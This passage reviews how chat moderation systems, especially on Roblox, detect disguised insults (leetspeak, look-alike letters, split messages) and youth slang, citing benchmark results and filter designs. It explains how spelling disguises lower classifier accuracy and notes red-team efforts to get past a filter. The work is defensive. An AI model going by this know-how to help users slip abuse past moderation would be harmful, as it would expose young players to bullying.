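Outsiders could not easily tell when Perspective improved, because Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers or a public list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known collection of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The 2017 results therefore come from a model that no longer exists, and are weak evidence of how Perspective would score the same spellings now.

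Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting new requests for access in February and is not offering direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that people can keep studying them, but nobody will be able to submit a new spelling after the service closes.

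In 2022, Emmery and colleagues tested cyberbullying classifiers by replacing words instead of changing letters. They trained a BERT classifier and a word-count classifier on messages from Ask.fm, MySpace, Twitter and YouTube. A separate program picked the words that seemed most important to the bullying, usually one to three per message, and language models suggested replacements. The replacements were not chosen to fool the classifiers being tested.

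On the original messages, the BERT classifier had an F1 of 0.61 and a recall of only 54%, so it missed almost half the bullying. With one of the milder word-replacement methods, F1 fell to 0.49 and recall to 42%. The word-count classifier's performance fell more. Some of this loss was appropriate because the program did not always preserve the insult. In one example, it changed "dweeb" to "teenager", which should lower the message's score. The experiment shows how heavily the classifiers relied on particular words, which is also why a changed spelling makes them less accurate, but it does not measure the effect of leetspeak.

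### Recent scores on clean and altered text

The most detailed direct comparisons so far concern Korean and Chinese. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used real posts from sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com to derive rules for disguising text. The rules cover changes based on sound, appearance, foreign scripts, the order and spacing of syllables, and added symbols. The researchers applied two, three or four types of change to each sentence in matched pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, then tested three classifiers that they had trained further on undisguised Korean text.

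| Classifier | F1 on clean text | F1 on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| HateBERT | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Random guessing would score about 0.50, because half the sentences are toxic. XLM-R fell from the best score to the worst, barely above guessing, so an operator who chose a classifier by its score on clean text would have picked the one that performed worst on disguised text. Several kinds of alteration in one sentence are a much harsher test than one digit in "idiot". Training on altered text recovered most of XLM-R's loss.

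Large language models seem to hold up better. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians of digital safety*, tested models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic on social media posts, product reviews and news articles, and concluded that they were robust to altered input. But reviews and articles are usually longer than chat messages and may leave more clues intact, as in the topic experiment. The models may therefore be less robust when the input is a three-word insult.

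Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, give more detailed figures for twelve recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They split some Chinese characters into their visible parts, for example writing the character for "add" as the characters for "strength" and "mouth". In others, they replaced parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts, which is closer to leetspeak. People had little trouble with either method, and two annotators who saw the altered characters without context identified the originals 99% of the time.

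Across 176,916 comparisons between original and altered versions, the share of harmful messages that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of acceptable or unclear messages that they labelled harmful rose by 4.7 points. Accuracy in sorting messages into four categories fell by 5.0 points. These losses are much smaller than XLM-R's, although the languages and alterations differ too much for a direct comparison.

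The models changed their answers more often than the fall in accuracy suggests. They kept only 75.7% of their correct decisions after the text was altered, so many wrong answers must have become right. Some of the messages were evidently borderline. Human annotators often disagreed about them at first, and on a smaller, balanced set of 157 messages the models agreed with the final labels only about 65% of the time even before any alteration.

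The models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when the researchers altered the words that mattered most to the label, 81.6% when they altered the other words, and 68.3% when they altered both. When the models received the messages as text, symbols from other scripts caused more trouble than split characters. Warning the models about disguised characters helped only slightly.

Wang and colleagues also examined where the models went wrong. They had each model copy the text as it appeared, restore the intended message and then give a verdict, and they recorded the first step that failed. Depending on how strictly they compared the texts, 17% to 34% of responses failed at copying, 10% to 15% at restoring the message, and 27% to 39% only at the verdict. Spelling alone is unlikely to explain the verdict errors, since the models also misjudged about a third of the unaltered messages in the balanced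 set. A program that restored every disguised word perfectly would therefore leave many of these errors in place.

False positives, by contrast, rose almost as much when only the less important words were altered (4.8 points) as when only the key words were (5.1 points). Strange characters in harmless parts of a message were enough to make some models label it abusive, so a teenager who decorates an innocent sentence with unusual symbols could be blocked for it.

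## Which methods recover the hidden meaning, and at what cost?

An operator can undo a disguise before the classifier scores the message, build or train the classifier to be less affected by disguises, or give it more of the conversation. The cheapest methods handle altered letters well but cannot decode a private code word.

### Undoing the disguise

Normalisation turns altered spellings back into standard ones before classification. If a player types "ur an i d 1 o o o t", a normaliser might join the single letters into "id1ooot", cut the run of o's to get "id1ot", and then replace "1" with "i". The classifier then scores "ur an idiot", a phrase like many in its training data. The operator doesn't have to retrain the classifier, and the steps take very little computing time.

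Each step can also damage ordinary text. Joining single letters turns the quiz answers "b a d" into "bad". Reducing every repeated letter to one turns "good" into "god". Cutting only runs of three or more down to two avoids this, but it turns "idiooot" into "idioot", which is still disguised.

Digits are harder still because one digit can have several readings. "1" stands for "i" in "id1ot", for "l" in "1oser" and for the number in "1v1", gamers' shorthand for a duel. A normaliser that always changes "1" to "i" produces "ioser" and "ivi". It could instead try every reading and look up the results in a dictionary. With three readings for each "1" and two for "0", "1d10t" has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 readings, and only "idiot" is a word. But "fa1l" could be "fail" or "fall", and the normaliser needs the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

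*Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, measures how much normalisation helps. The normaliser replaces look-alike Greek and Cyrillic letters, closes up spaced-out words, shortens repeated letters and reverses leetspeak, but leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses alone. The researchers disguised 520 harmful requests, mostly about crime, in several ways. On the undisguised requests, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.496, averaged over five categories of harm.

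| Disguise | F1 without normalisation | F1 with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 |
| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 |

Normalisation recovered most of the loss for single disguises and a little over half for combined ones. The researchers call the test "partly closed loop" because they wrote both the disguises and the program that reverses them. A teenager trying to evade moderation would probably find disguises that the program does not cover. Because all 520 requests were harmful, the test also can't measure how often normalisation makes an innocent message look abusive.

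### Approximate matching

Approximate matching leaves the message as it is and looks for words close to a banned one. It measures closeness by edit distance, the fewest single-character edits that turn one word into the other. A one-edit rule for "idiot" catches "id1ot" and "idioot", but it also blocks a pupil's message to friends about English homework if it contains "idiom".

A rule that blocks any word within one edit of a listed insult misses "1d10t", which is three edits from "idiot". Raising the limit to three would catch it, but would also block "riot", "idol" and "pilot". Short insults match harmless words even at a limit of one, since "fat" is one edit from "cat", "hat", "fan", "flat" and "fast".

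An operator can reduce the damage by counting likely character swaps as smaller edits. If swapping "i" for "1" or "o" for "0" counts as 0.2 and any other edit counts as 1, "1d10t" is 0.6 from "idiot" and "idiom" is 1.0 away, so a limit of 0.7 catches "1d10t" but not "idiom". However, someone has to predict the swaps. The operator could also exempt every word in the dictionary, but this doesn't protect names or new slang, and players can use "idiom" as an insult once they notice that it gets through.

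### Models that read letters or bytes

The byte-based model that Lees and colleagues tested held up best against substituted letters, partly because it avoids the disruption that changed characters cause in a sequence of tokens. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared five types of tokenizer and found that, at the same noise level, changing characters disturbed this sequence 6 to 10 times as much as changing words. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to errors than those that use smaller pieces.

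Reading bytes instead of tokens makes the input longer. "Ur an idiot" might be four tokens, but it is 11 bytes. In the attention step, a standard model compares every unit with every other, so the number of comparisons rises from 4² = 16 to 11² = 121. Merging bytes into blocks early in the calculation can save time, but it makes the model more complicated. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes keeping ordinary tokens and adding up to 16 bytes of spelling information to each, with negligible extra computation. This may help less with disguised insults, because "id1ot" would still be split into several tokens.

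Other changes to a model's design may bring only small gains. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) tested a hate speech classifier that combines a language model with a second kind of network. Deleting 15% of the characters in tweets lowered the classifier's F1 by 18.9 points, compared with 21.3 points for the language model alone.

### Training on disguised examples

An operator can train the classifier on disguised messages instead of redesigning it. The best test of this is KOTOX, the Korean dataset that Lee and colleagues built for the comparison of clean and altered text described earlier. They started with 7,555 pairs of toxic sentences and neutral counterparts, and kept 2,294 after checking them by hand.

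For each pair, a program picks a disguise rule at random and applies it to both sentences. It checks that the result is valid and that the new rule doesn't undo or garble an earlier one. If the check fails, the program tries another rule. It repeats this until it has applied two, three or four kinds of disguise, making one version of the pair for each number. This produces 6,882 disguised pairs, 5,505 for training and the rest for validation and testing.

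Disguising the neutral sentences too is important because, if only the toxic ones contained strange characters, a classifier could score well by flagging those characters.

The dataset supports three tasks. The first uses a classifier to sort disguised sentences into toxic and neutral. The second uses a language model to restore a disguised neutral sentence to its original form. The third and hardest is to turn a disguised toxic sentence into a readable, harmless one with the same basic meaning.

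Lee and colleagues compared three classifiers on the first task before and after fine-tuning (further training). Each cell gives the F1 score on ordinary text, then on disguised text.

| Fine-tuning | XLM-R | RoBERTa | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 / 0.57 | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.37 / 0.36 |
| On ordinary text | 0.95 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.66 |
| On disguised text | 0.96 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.72 |
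| On both | 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.78 / 0.71 |

RoBERTa and HateBERT were English classifiers, so their low starting scores on Korean mean little. Fine-tuning XLM-R on ordinary text made it much better at ordinary text but slightly worse at disguised text. Fine-tuning it on disguised text raised its score on disguised text to 0.90 without lowering its score on ordinary text. *Baszta* likewise reports almost no change on ordinary text when the researchers added altered examples to the training data (average F1 of 0.900 with them and 0.898 without).

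However, the same rules produced both the training and test sentences in KOTOX, so the 0.90 measures how well XLM-R learned those rules. It could still fail on disguises that nobody has written a rule for.

Restoring the text was much harder than classifying it. Lee and colleagues scored the restored neutral sentences from 0 to 100 by how many letter sequences they shared with the originals. Three Korean speakers averaged 82. GPT-4.1 scored 53 after seeing five examples, and three smaller models scored 34 to 40 after fine-tuning. On 144 disguised reviews from real websites, the smaller models scored 22 to 31. An operator who wants to know whether a disguised message is abusive should therefore not require a perfect restoration first.

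On the third task, all four language models restored more of the original text when given five examples than when given none, but their output also scored slightly higher for toxicity on Perspective. They often uncovered the insult without removing it. Fine-tuning substantially lowered the toxicity scores of the three smaller models.

Researchers can also overestimate a defence by testing it on examples the model has already learned. *Baszta* reports that its classifier's training data contained 765 of the 900 altered test items in PL-Guard, the Polish benchmark, and 899 of the 900 unaltered ones. The classifier had performed no worse on the altered items than on the unaltered ones. *Baszta* attributes this to memorisation and excludes the benchmark from its results.

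A higher accuracy score doesn't always mean that a method will work better on new texts. In *Using Machine Learning to Enhance the Detection of Obfuscated Abusive Words*, Nabangi, Zakaria and Ndibwile (2026) used 100 Swahili texts, all abusive, and trained classifiers to identify which were disguised. A decision tree, which sorts texts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 99% accuracy, while a random forest, which combines many such trees, reached 82%. The researchers suspect that the decision tree overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of these texts that would not hold for new ones.

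Even if the 99% figure is sound, it does not show that the program can find abuse, because the program was never tested on separating abusive texts from harmless ones. Used as a filter, it might flag any message with unusual spelling. Nabangi and colleagues left out the dataset's 100 disguised texts that were not abusive, which would have tested this.

### Giving a language model the written rules

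A classifier learns the rules from its training labels, so the operator has to retrain it when the rules change. With a large language model, the operator can edit the written rules instead. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the operator combines an instruction, the policy and the message into one prompt. The model estimates the probability that the message breaks the policy, and the operator applies a threshold to that estimate, as with any other classifier.

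In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested how much a written policy helps models that read both text and images moderate 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers labelled every post themselves. Some prompts contained only a short definition of each type of violation, while others added the reasons for the rules, detailed instructions with exceptions, or both. The detailed instructions roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

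On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 with the full policy had 55% precision and 67% recall. Bluesky's own system had 100% precision but caught only 12% of the violations. The sample contained just 27 violations, so a few different answers would noticeably change these figures. The researchers didn't select posts for disguised language, so the test shows that models can apply a policy but doesn't show whether they can recognize disguised insults, which a filter would also need to do.

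Majumdar and colleagues also tried showing the models past moderation decisions. The best version did about as well as the written policy (for Gemini, an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60) but took about three times as much time and money.

Even the cheaper method is far too expensive to use on every message on a large platform. Running Gemini on the 4,000 posts cost $26 to $49, depending on the length of the policy, or about 0.7 to 1.2 cents a post. Roblox handles an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. At those prices, checking them all would cost roughly $40 million to $75 million a day. Chat messages are shorter than posts and contain no images, so the cost would be lower, but each message or batch would still have to include the policy.

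Time is the other constraint. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can weigh more of the policy, but players wait longer for the message. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model with a fast setting that gives only a verdict and a slower one that first explains which rules apply. A live filter could use the fast setting, and staff reviewing an appeal could use the slow one. The model in *AdaGuard* (2026) can write out its reasoning only for the rules it predicts will be hard to apply. *LPG* (2026) instead limits the reasoning to a fixed sequence, in which the model works out the intent of the message and then considers only the relevant rules.

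### Reading several messages together

None of these methods can catch an insult split across messages, such as "ur an", "id" and "iot", if the filter scores each message alone. The filter has to keep recent messages, join them and score the result. Joining only one sender's messages is safer for split words, because otherwise one player's "u r" and the next player's "dumb luck" can look like an insult.

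The amount of conversation the model reads at once also matters. In their Roblox audit, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues chose blocks of 50 lines to keep exchanges together without making the text so long that the model overlooked the middle. Fixed blocks need less computation because the model reads each line only once, but an insult that starts on line 50 and ends on line 51 is split between two blocks. A filter that reads a moving window of the last ten messages would catch that insult, but would process each message up to ten times.

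In live chat, the other players have already read "ur an" and "id" by the time "iot" arrives. By then the filter can only block the last piece, which may be enough to spoil the insult, or penalise the sender. A ten-message window is too short to catch slower abuse, such as a daily taunt, so the operator would need a record that goes back days or weeks.

Roblox has published a small model that works this way, although it detects attempts to share or obtain personal information, not bullying. The model receives the message and the preceding chat, with the user being examined labelled "t" and the others "s1", "s2" and so on. If the chat is too long, the oldest lines are dropped. Roblox reports an F1 of 90.5% on its internal test, compared with 63.4% for the previous version, which received only the target user's text. Context probably accounts for part of the gain, but Roblox also expanded the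 training data from 17 languages to 189 and trained the model against simulated attempts to evade it.

### Roblox's filter of March 2026

Since no method is both cheap and good at hard cases, a large platform can combine several. In March 2026, the company described such a system in Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility*, the announcement that also introduced rephrasing. Its filter has three parts:

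- Rules that staff can use to block new kinds of forbidden content within minutes.
- Small specialised models, trained with the help of a larger one, that are quick and good at narrow tasks.
- Very large models that receive the messages about which the small models are uncertain.

Roblox says that very large models are too slow to check everything in real time and often increase false positives, while small models can't reason well about changing language.

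Only uncertain messages should go to the large model because it costs much more to run. Suppose a platform handles 10 million messages a day, of which 100,000 are abusive, and that the small model costs $1 per million messages and the large one $1,000 per million.

| Small model's score | Messages | Abusive messages among them | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 9,640,000 | 15,000 | Deliver |
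| 0.30 to 0.80 | 300,000 | 35,000 | Ask the large model |
| Above 0.80 | 60,000 | 50,000 | Block |

Sending every message to the large model would cost $10,000 a day. Sending only the uncertain 3% would cost $300, plus $10 for the small model, and the slower check would not delay the other 97%. The small model alone, blocking only scores above 0.80, would have a recall of 50%. Adding a perfect large model would raise recall to 85%, because it would catch all 35,000 abusive messages in the middle row.

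The large model could not raise recall any further, because it never receives the 15,000 abusive messages that the small model scores as safe. "1d10t", with its score of 0.61 in the first example, would get a second check, but "ur an id1ot", which the word-count classifier scored at 0.15, would reach its target without one. The small model therefore has to score disguised insults high enough to trigger the second check, and training on altered examples can help with that. Operators could also send the large model a random sample of the messages scored as safe, to find out what the small model is missing.

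Roblox says the combined filter is better at detecting leetspeak and more sophisticated disguises but gives no figures for either. The 20-fold reduction in false negatives it announced applies to people sharing or asking for personal information, such as phone numbers, so it isn't evidence of the same improvement against bullying. A phone number has a recognisable form, and requests for one usually have a clear purpose, but recognising an insult may require knowing what happened at school.

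### Why keep simple rules?

Word lists are still useful even if language models can decode most disguised language. A rule takes effect as soon as someone writes it, gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run. When a user appeals, staff can see which rule blocked the message. A large model can generate an explanation for its verdict, but that explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

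Rules can also help where models disagree. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia et al., 2026) describes a system that sorts chat from the game World of Tanks into six categories, from harmless to extremist. Two small language models agreed on about 94% of messages, and the system accepted their shared answer. For the other 6%, it used word statistics from the training data, a multilingual list of swear words and rules about the target of an insult. The target matters because "kill that Tiger" refers to a tank in this game.

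The rules raised average F1 across the six categories from 0.603 to 0.644 but left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 90.6%. The gain came mainly in rare, serious categories. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, only about three of its 5,375 messages were extremist and seven or eight were threats. Because the average weights every category equally, a few corrected answers in these categories could account for much of the improvement.

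The rules also have gaps. Guragain and colleagues treat an insult with no stated target as harmless when the models disagree, so a player who types "idiot" at a teammate might not be flagged. It is therefore safer to use rules for clear cases and leave doubtful ones to a model that can read the context.

Older statistical methods are worth keeping for comparison. On ordinary Polish text, *Baszta* reports an average F1 of 0.868 for a simple classifier based on word and letter sequences, which trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, and 0.911 for the language model. A small operator could start with the simple classifier, add a normaliser, and pay for a larger model only if tests on its own messages show a worthwhile gain.

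### Privacy and upkeep

All these defences need access to the readable text. In its response to the UK regulator Ofcom, Roblox says, "We do not encrypt communication", and describes automated and human checks on what users write. With end-to-end encryption, the filter would have to run on the user's phone. A compact model might fit there, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* describes one designed partly for devices with limited computing power. But passing uncertain messages to a very large model would usually mean sending private text off the phone.

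Reading several messages together reduces privacy further, because the operator has to keep more of a teenager's conversation for longer. Replacing usernames with labels such as "s1" gives limited protection if the messages themselves contain names, schools or secrets. Running the large model on the operator's own machines avoids sharing chats with another company, but the operator has to buy or rent the hardware.

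Filters need constant updating because users keep inventing new disguises. *Algorithmically Supported Moderation in Children's Online Communities* (Tan, 2017) describes a website, built for the children's programming site Scratch, where people could review and label comments. The labels kept a classifier up to date with new kinds of abuse, so staff had less need to maintain a word list. The classifier reached an F1 of 73%.

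Roblox (2025) uses failed attempts in much the same way. To train its personal information classifier, staff collected messages that users sent soon after the filter had blocked an earlier one, because some of these were successful second attempts. They also labelled messages that the model classified with low confidence and generated artificial examples of rarer requests. They asked moderators and language models to try to get past the filter, and added the successful attempts to the training data. The model processes at least 90% of requests in under 100 milliseconds, so most of the extra work happens before anyone sends a message.

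Labelling requires judgement as well as time. Roblox has several people label the same examples, and if they agree less than 80% of the time, it reconsiders the policy or the labellers' training. Because retraining a model takes time, the company is also exploring software that would write rules from user reports. These could block a new insult sooner, but false reports could produce bad rules.

Smaller companies can avoid some of this expense by using models that others have released. ROOST, which shares open-source safety tools, now offers Roblox's personal information classifier and Sentinel, a program that looks for the most serious risks in large volumes of chat. Operators still need to test these models on their own users, and the models can become outdated quickly. The first version of Roblox's classifier scored 94% on Roblox's English test in 2025 but only 63% on a later, updated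 test. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the later test gave that version less of the conversation, but an operator relying on the original score would have had no warning of a drop.

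## Can classifiers understand youth slang that is spelled normally?

Normalisation turns "id1ot" back into "idiot", but it has nothing to correct when an insult uses ordinary words spelled normally. If a teenager types "let him cook" to mock another player, the normaliser leaves the message unchanged. The classifier then has to work out from three ambiguous words whether the sender is being kind or cruel.

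"Let him cook" means roughly "leave him to it, he knows what he's doing". *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes two conversations between gamers who use the phrase. In the first, a player recommends someone's stream, a friend says the streamer is brilliant at building, and the player agrees with "Fr fr let him cook" ("fr" is short for "for real"). In the second, a player scoffs at somebody who wants a duel. A friend replies "Let him cook lmaoo", and the two predict his defeat with "Watch this L" (a loss) and a row of skull emoji. Here the phrase means that he is about to embarrass himself and they want to watch.

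Adding two letters is sometimes enough to turn praise into mockery. "You ate that up" is a compliment, but in one example someone replies to a selfie with "You ate that up ig" ("I guess") and a skull emoji, and the poster deletes the selfie.

A word list can't separate a word's slang use from its ordinary use. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) searched 185,795 Urban Dictionary entries for 118 terms used in LGBTQ communities. Some of these terms, such as "bear", "tea" and "drag", are also everyday words. Of the 3,184 sentences that matched, 58% used the term in an unrelated sense.

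Even a perfectly trained classifier can't distinguish mocking uses of a phrase from sincere ones if the phrase is its only input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of every 1,000 uses of "let him cook" on a platform are mockery and the rest are compliments. The classifier can do no better than give every use a 0.40 probability of mockery. If the platform sets its blocking threshold below 0.40, it blocks all 1,000 messages, including the 600 compliments. If it sets the threshold higher, it delivers them all, including the 400 taunts.

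The next message helps a lot in distinguishing mocking uses from friendly ones. If laughter or "L" follows 70% of 400 mocking uses and 10% of 600 friendly ones, it follows 280 mocking uses and 60 friendly ones. The probability of mockery is then 280 / (280 + 60) ≈ 82% when such a reply appears, and 120 / (120 + 540) ≈ 18% when it doesn't. In live chat, though, the reply comes too late for the filter to block the mocking message.

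### The Gen Alpha study

Mehta was about to start ninth grade when the paper appeared. With Giunchiglia, a computer scientist at the University of Trento, she collected 100 expressions that Generation Alpha (people born from 2010 to 2024) used in games, on social media and in videos. They tested 24 young users aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models on what each expression means, how its meaning varies with context, and whether people can use it to do harm.

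| Group | Harmful use | Context | Basic meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young users | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Moderators | 38% | 45% | 72% |
| Parents | 35% | 42% | 68% |
| Claude | 42.3% | 56.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4 | 38.4% | 52.3% | 64.2% |
| Gemini | 36.2% | 48.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 | 32.5% | 42.1% | 58.3% |

The parents and moderators understood most of the expressions but recognised little more than a third of the harmful uses. The models did about as well as the adults. The models detected 66% to 76% of direct insults, but only 38% to 49% of hostility hidden in friendly-looking phrases and 32% to 42% of hostility in expressions whose meaning had changed. If these figures are roughly right, passing a doubtful message from the software to a moderator won't help much, because the moderator doesn't understand it either.

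The exact figures are open to doubt, partly because the young participants helped define the correct answers, so their scores partly measure whether they agree with themselves. The paper describes stratified sampling, but according to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*, Mehta recruited 24 of her friends to create the dataset, and friends share slang. Her school is in Cupertino, California, and teenagers elsewhere might have scored lower on the same expressions.

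The groups also took different tests. The young users explained the expressions in their own words after seeing screenshots from the platforms, the parents filled in an online questionnaire, and the moderators judged test cases chosen partly because they were borderline. The models received each expression without any conversation around it, and a request to identify "any potential safety concerns or harmful interpretations". This task differs from moderation because a model could correctly answer that people sometimes say "let him cook" sarcastically and still misjudge a particular message. A model that failed the question might also recognise the sarcasm when the conversation included laughter.

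Some of the scores seem inconsistent. A separate table of the models' "context understanding" gives Claude 71.2% for gaming, 68.9% for social media and 62.3% for mixed settings, but its overall context score is 56.2%, lower than all three. The other models' scores have the same problem. Each model's three scores average close to its score for basic meaning, so the table may be mislabeled.

With only 12 moderators and 18 parents, the three-point difference between the two groups isn't meaningful. The gap between the adults and the young users is too wide to be due to chance, but the circular scoring and the different tests probably exaggerate it. The results for the models are the least useful today because GPT-4 came out in 2023, Llama 3 came out in 2024, and the paper doesn't specify which versions of Claude and Gemini it tested.

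### When a word changes after training

A classifier learns what a word meant in its training examples, but the meaning can change after training. If 50 of every 1,000 uses of "let him cook" in those examples were mocking, the classifier will still score the phrase at about 0.05 when mocking uses have risen to 400 in every 1,000. *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang* (Ishita and Mamidi, 2025) gives examples of change in both directions: "clown" went from an entertainer to an insult, and "sick" from ill to impressive. An outdated classifier can therefore miss new insults and block new compliments. People fall behind too; parents in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study recognised only 31% of expressions that were less than three months old.

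Ishita and Mamidi also asked four systems, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0, to translate more than 100 slang terms into Hindi. About 89% of the errors came from missing the cultural meaning. For example, Google Translate translated "basic" in "This outfit is so basic" as a word for "fundamental".

Newer models recognize far more slang, at least in Chinese. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines words that look harmless but have acquired a hostile or otherwise risky meaning. "Android", for instance, can mean a person of low status, in contrast to owners of Apple phones. On 490 sentences with such meanings, Perspective detected 5.9%, GPT-4o 55.8% and Gemini 3 Flash preview 91.8%. Gemini's overall accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged only about four of 134 sentences in which the new words were harmless, so it was not simply flagging everything. The two language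 models were about equally good on ordinary toxic language, so Gemini's advantage evidently came from its more recent vocabulary.

An operator can also let a model look words up. Cui and colleagues trained a small model to pick out a suspicious term, send it to a search engine, read the results and then classify the sentence. It detected 92.9% of the risky sentences, slightly more than Gemini, but it had the advantage that its training terms came from the same lexicon as the test. When they trained the model without the search tool, detection of terms the original model had recognized hardly changed (91.7% with search, 90.7% without), but detection of terms it had not recognized fell from 94.1% to 85.2%.

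Searching for a definition works only for words that somebody has explained online. Cui and colleagues included a term only if its risky meaning showed up on the first page of search results, so their test leaves out slang that is a few days old and jokes that belong to one school, such as saying "Happy Tuesday" to a boy who once cried on a Tuesday. Even a correct definition isn't always enough. In one sentence the model recognised that "little fairy" was derogatory, but the surrounding words were about acting cute, and it judged the sentence safe. The terms also included euphemisms for sex and crime, and insults were among the hardest to detect, so the overall figures probably overstate how well the systems detect bullying.

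No published study appears to have repeated Mehta and Giunchiglia's test with 2026 models. Denitto and Savoldi tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they asked it to define terms, with or without an example sentence, and had removed hostile examples from their data. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) points out that most tests of new words use multiple-choice questions or translation. Today's models very likely know what "let him cook" means and that people can say it sarcastically, but nobody has measured how often they recognise the sarcasm in a real chat between thirteen-year-olds.

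### New slurs and the Discord messages

Slurs should be an easier case than "let him cook". Once a classifier has learned a new slur, its use is strong evidence of abuse, though not proof, since a victim may be quoting it. In *Youth language and emerging slurs*, Fillies and Paschke (2025) examined how well hate speech classifiers based on BERT, the 2018 word-piece model, handle recent slurs in young people's language. They developed a technique for finding these slurs and built three sets of test sentences, one with emerging slurs, one with established slurs and one to check for overfitting.

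The comparison between the first two sets matters most because it separates classifiers that are out of date, which recognise the established slurs but miss the emerging ones, from those that are weak on both. Fillies and Paschke compared three research systems and one commercial system in this way, using a measure they call the Youth Language Bias Score, and concluded that adolescent language affects how well classifiers perform.

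The researchers then fine-tuned a classifier on youth language, and they say it is the first made specifically for young people's language online. The third test set is useful here because a classifier that has learned a new slur may start to flag every sentence that contains it, including "he keeps calling me that word". The study covers only slurs, so it can't show whether the same training would help with whole phrases that are usually friendly.

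*Coded term discovery for online hate speech detection* describes a program that finds new hateful expressions, in this case antisemitic ones. It picks out the expressions most typical of each post, discards garbled and already familiar ones, and uses a language model to keep those closest in meaning to known hateful terms. It then removes any that mention Jewish topics openly, which leaves the coded ones. Because the program looks for terms that resemble known abuse, it would probably miss a compliment that had become a taunt.

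Training data from young people is scarce and hard to create. The best-known English collection comes from *Hateful Messages* (Fillies, Peikert and Paschke, 2023). It contains 88,395 messages sent between March 2021 and June 2022 in one public chat room on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. The researchers labelled 5,671 of the messages (about 6.4%) as hateful. They chose the room because it contained a lot of hate speech, so this percentage is not an estimate of how common hate speech is among teenagers.

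It's also unclear how many of the writers were teenagers, because only about 30 of the 249 users gave an age. Their average age was under 20, and nine said they were 14 to 17. One user, who gave no age, wrote 38% of all the messages and 44% of the hateful ones, so the collection has the same weakness as the Twitter dataset whose abuse came mostly from one or two people.

The five people who labelled the messages were students aged 21 to 58, and none was a native English speaker. They skipped 5,689 messages that they could not understand or classify, slightly more than they labelled as hateful. Many of the skipped messages were probably emoji or text in other scripts, but some may have been slang that a teenager would have recognised.

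Fillies and colleagues also calculated which words were most typical of hateful messages. Their score subtracts one measure of association from another, and it simplifies to

score of a word = log (its share of words in hateful messages / its share of words in other messages)

If "clown" made up 8 of every 10,000 words in hateful messages and 2 of every 10,000 elsewhere, the ratio would be 4 and the score, its base-2 logarithm, would be 2. A word that is equally common in both scores 0. Well-known slurs scored highest, partly because one step in choosing the room was a keyword search for derogatory terms. "Cook" would score close to 0 if friends used it as often as bullies, however much it hurt the people it mocked.

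### Who said it, and did they mean it?

Whether a remark hurts depends partly on who makes it. In *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with 66 Chinese participants aged 13 to 21. The participants contributed messages they had received and labelled others from public datasets, producing a collection of 5,092 messages that adults had considered harmless. Participants were less likely to find a remark hurtful from a friend, partner or relative than from a stranger. But when a remark from someone close did hurt, they tended to rate it as more harmful than a stranger's, perhaps because they expected support from that person.

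A filter that always went easier on friends would miss some of the worst messages. A platform also may not know who a user's real friends are, since a classmate on someone's friend list may be the person bullying them.

Li and colleagues then tested whether such background helps a language model. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 67.7% when they gave it the young person's age and gender and details such as who had sent the message. Even the higher figure is low, but the test deliberately used only messages that adults had seen nothing wrong with. The model tended to miss short, sarcastic remarks such as "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not", and it wrongly flagged jokes and venting. The extra information also made some models overestimate the danger more often. GLM-4, for example, rated 1,275 low-risk messages as medium or high risk, up from 1,170 without it.

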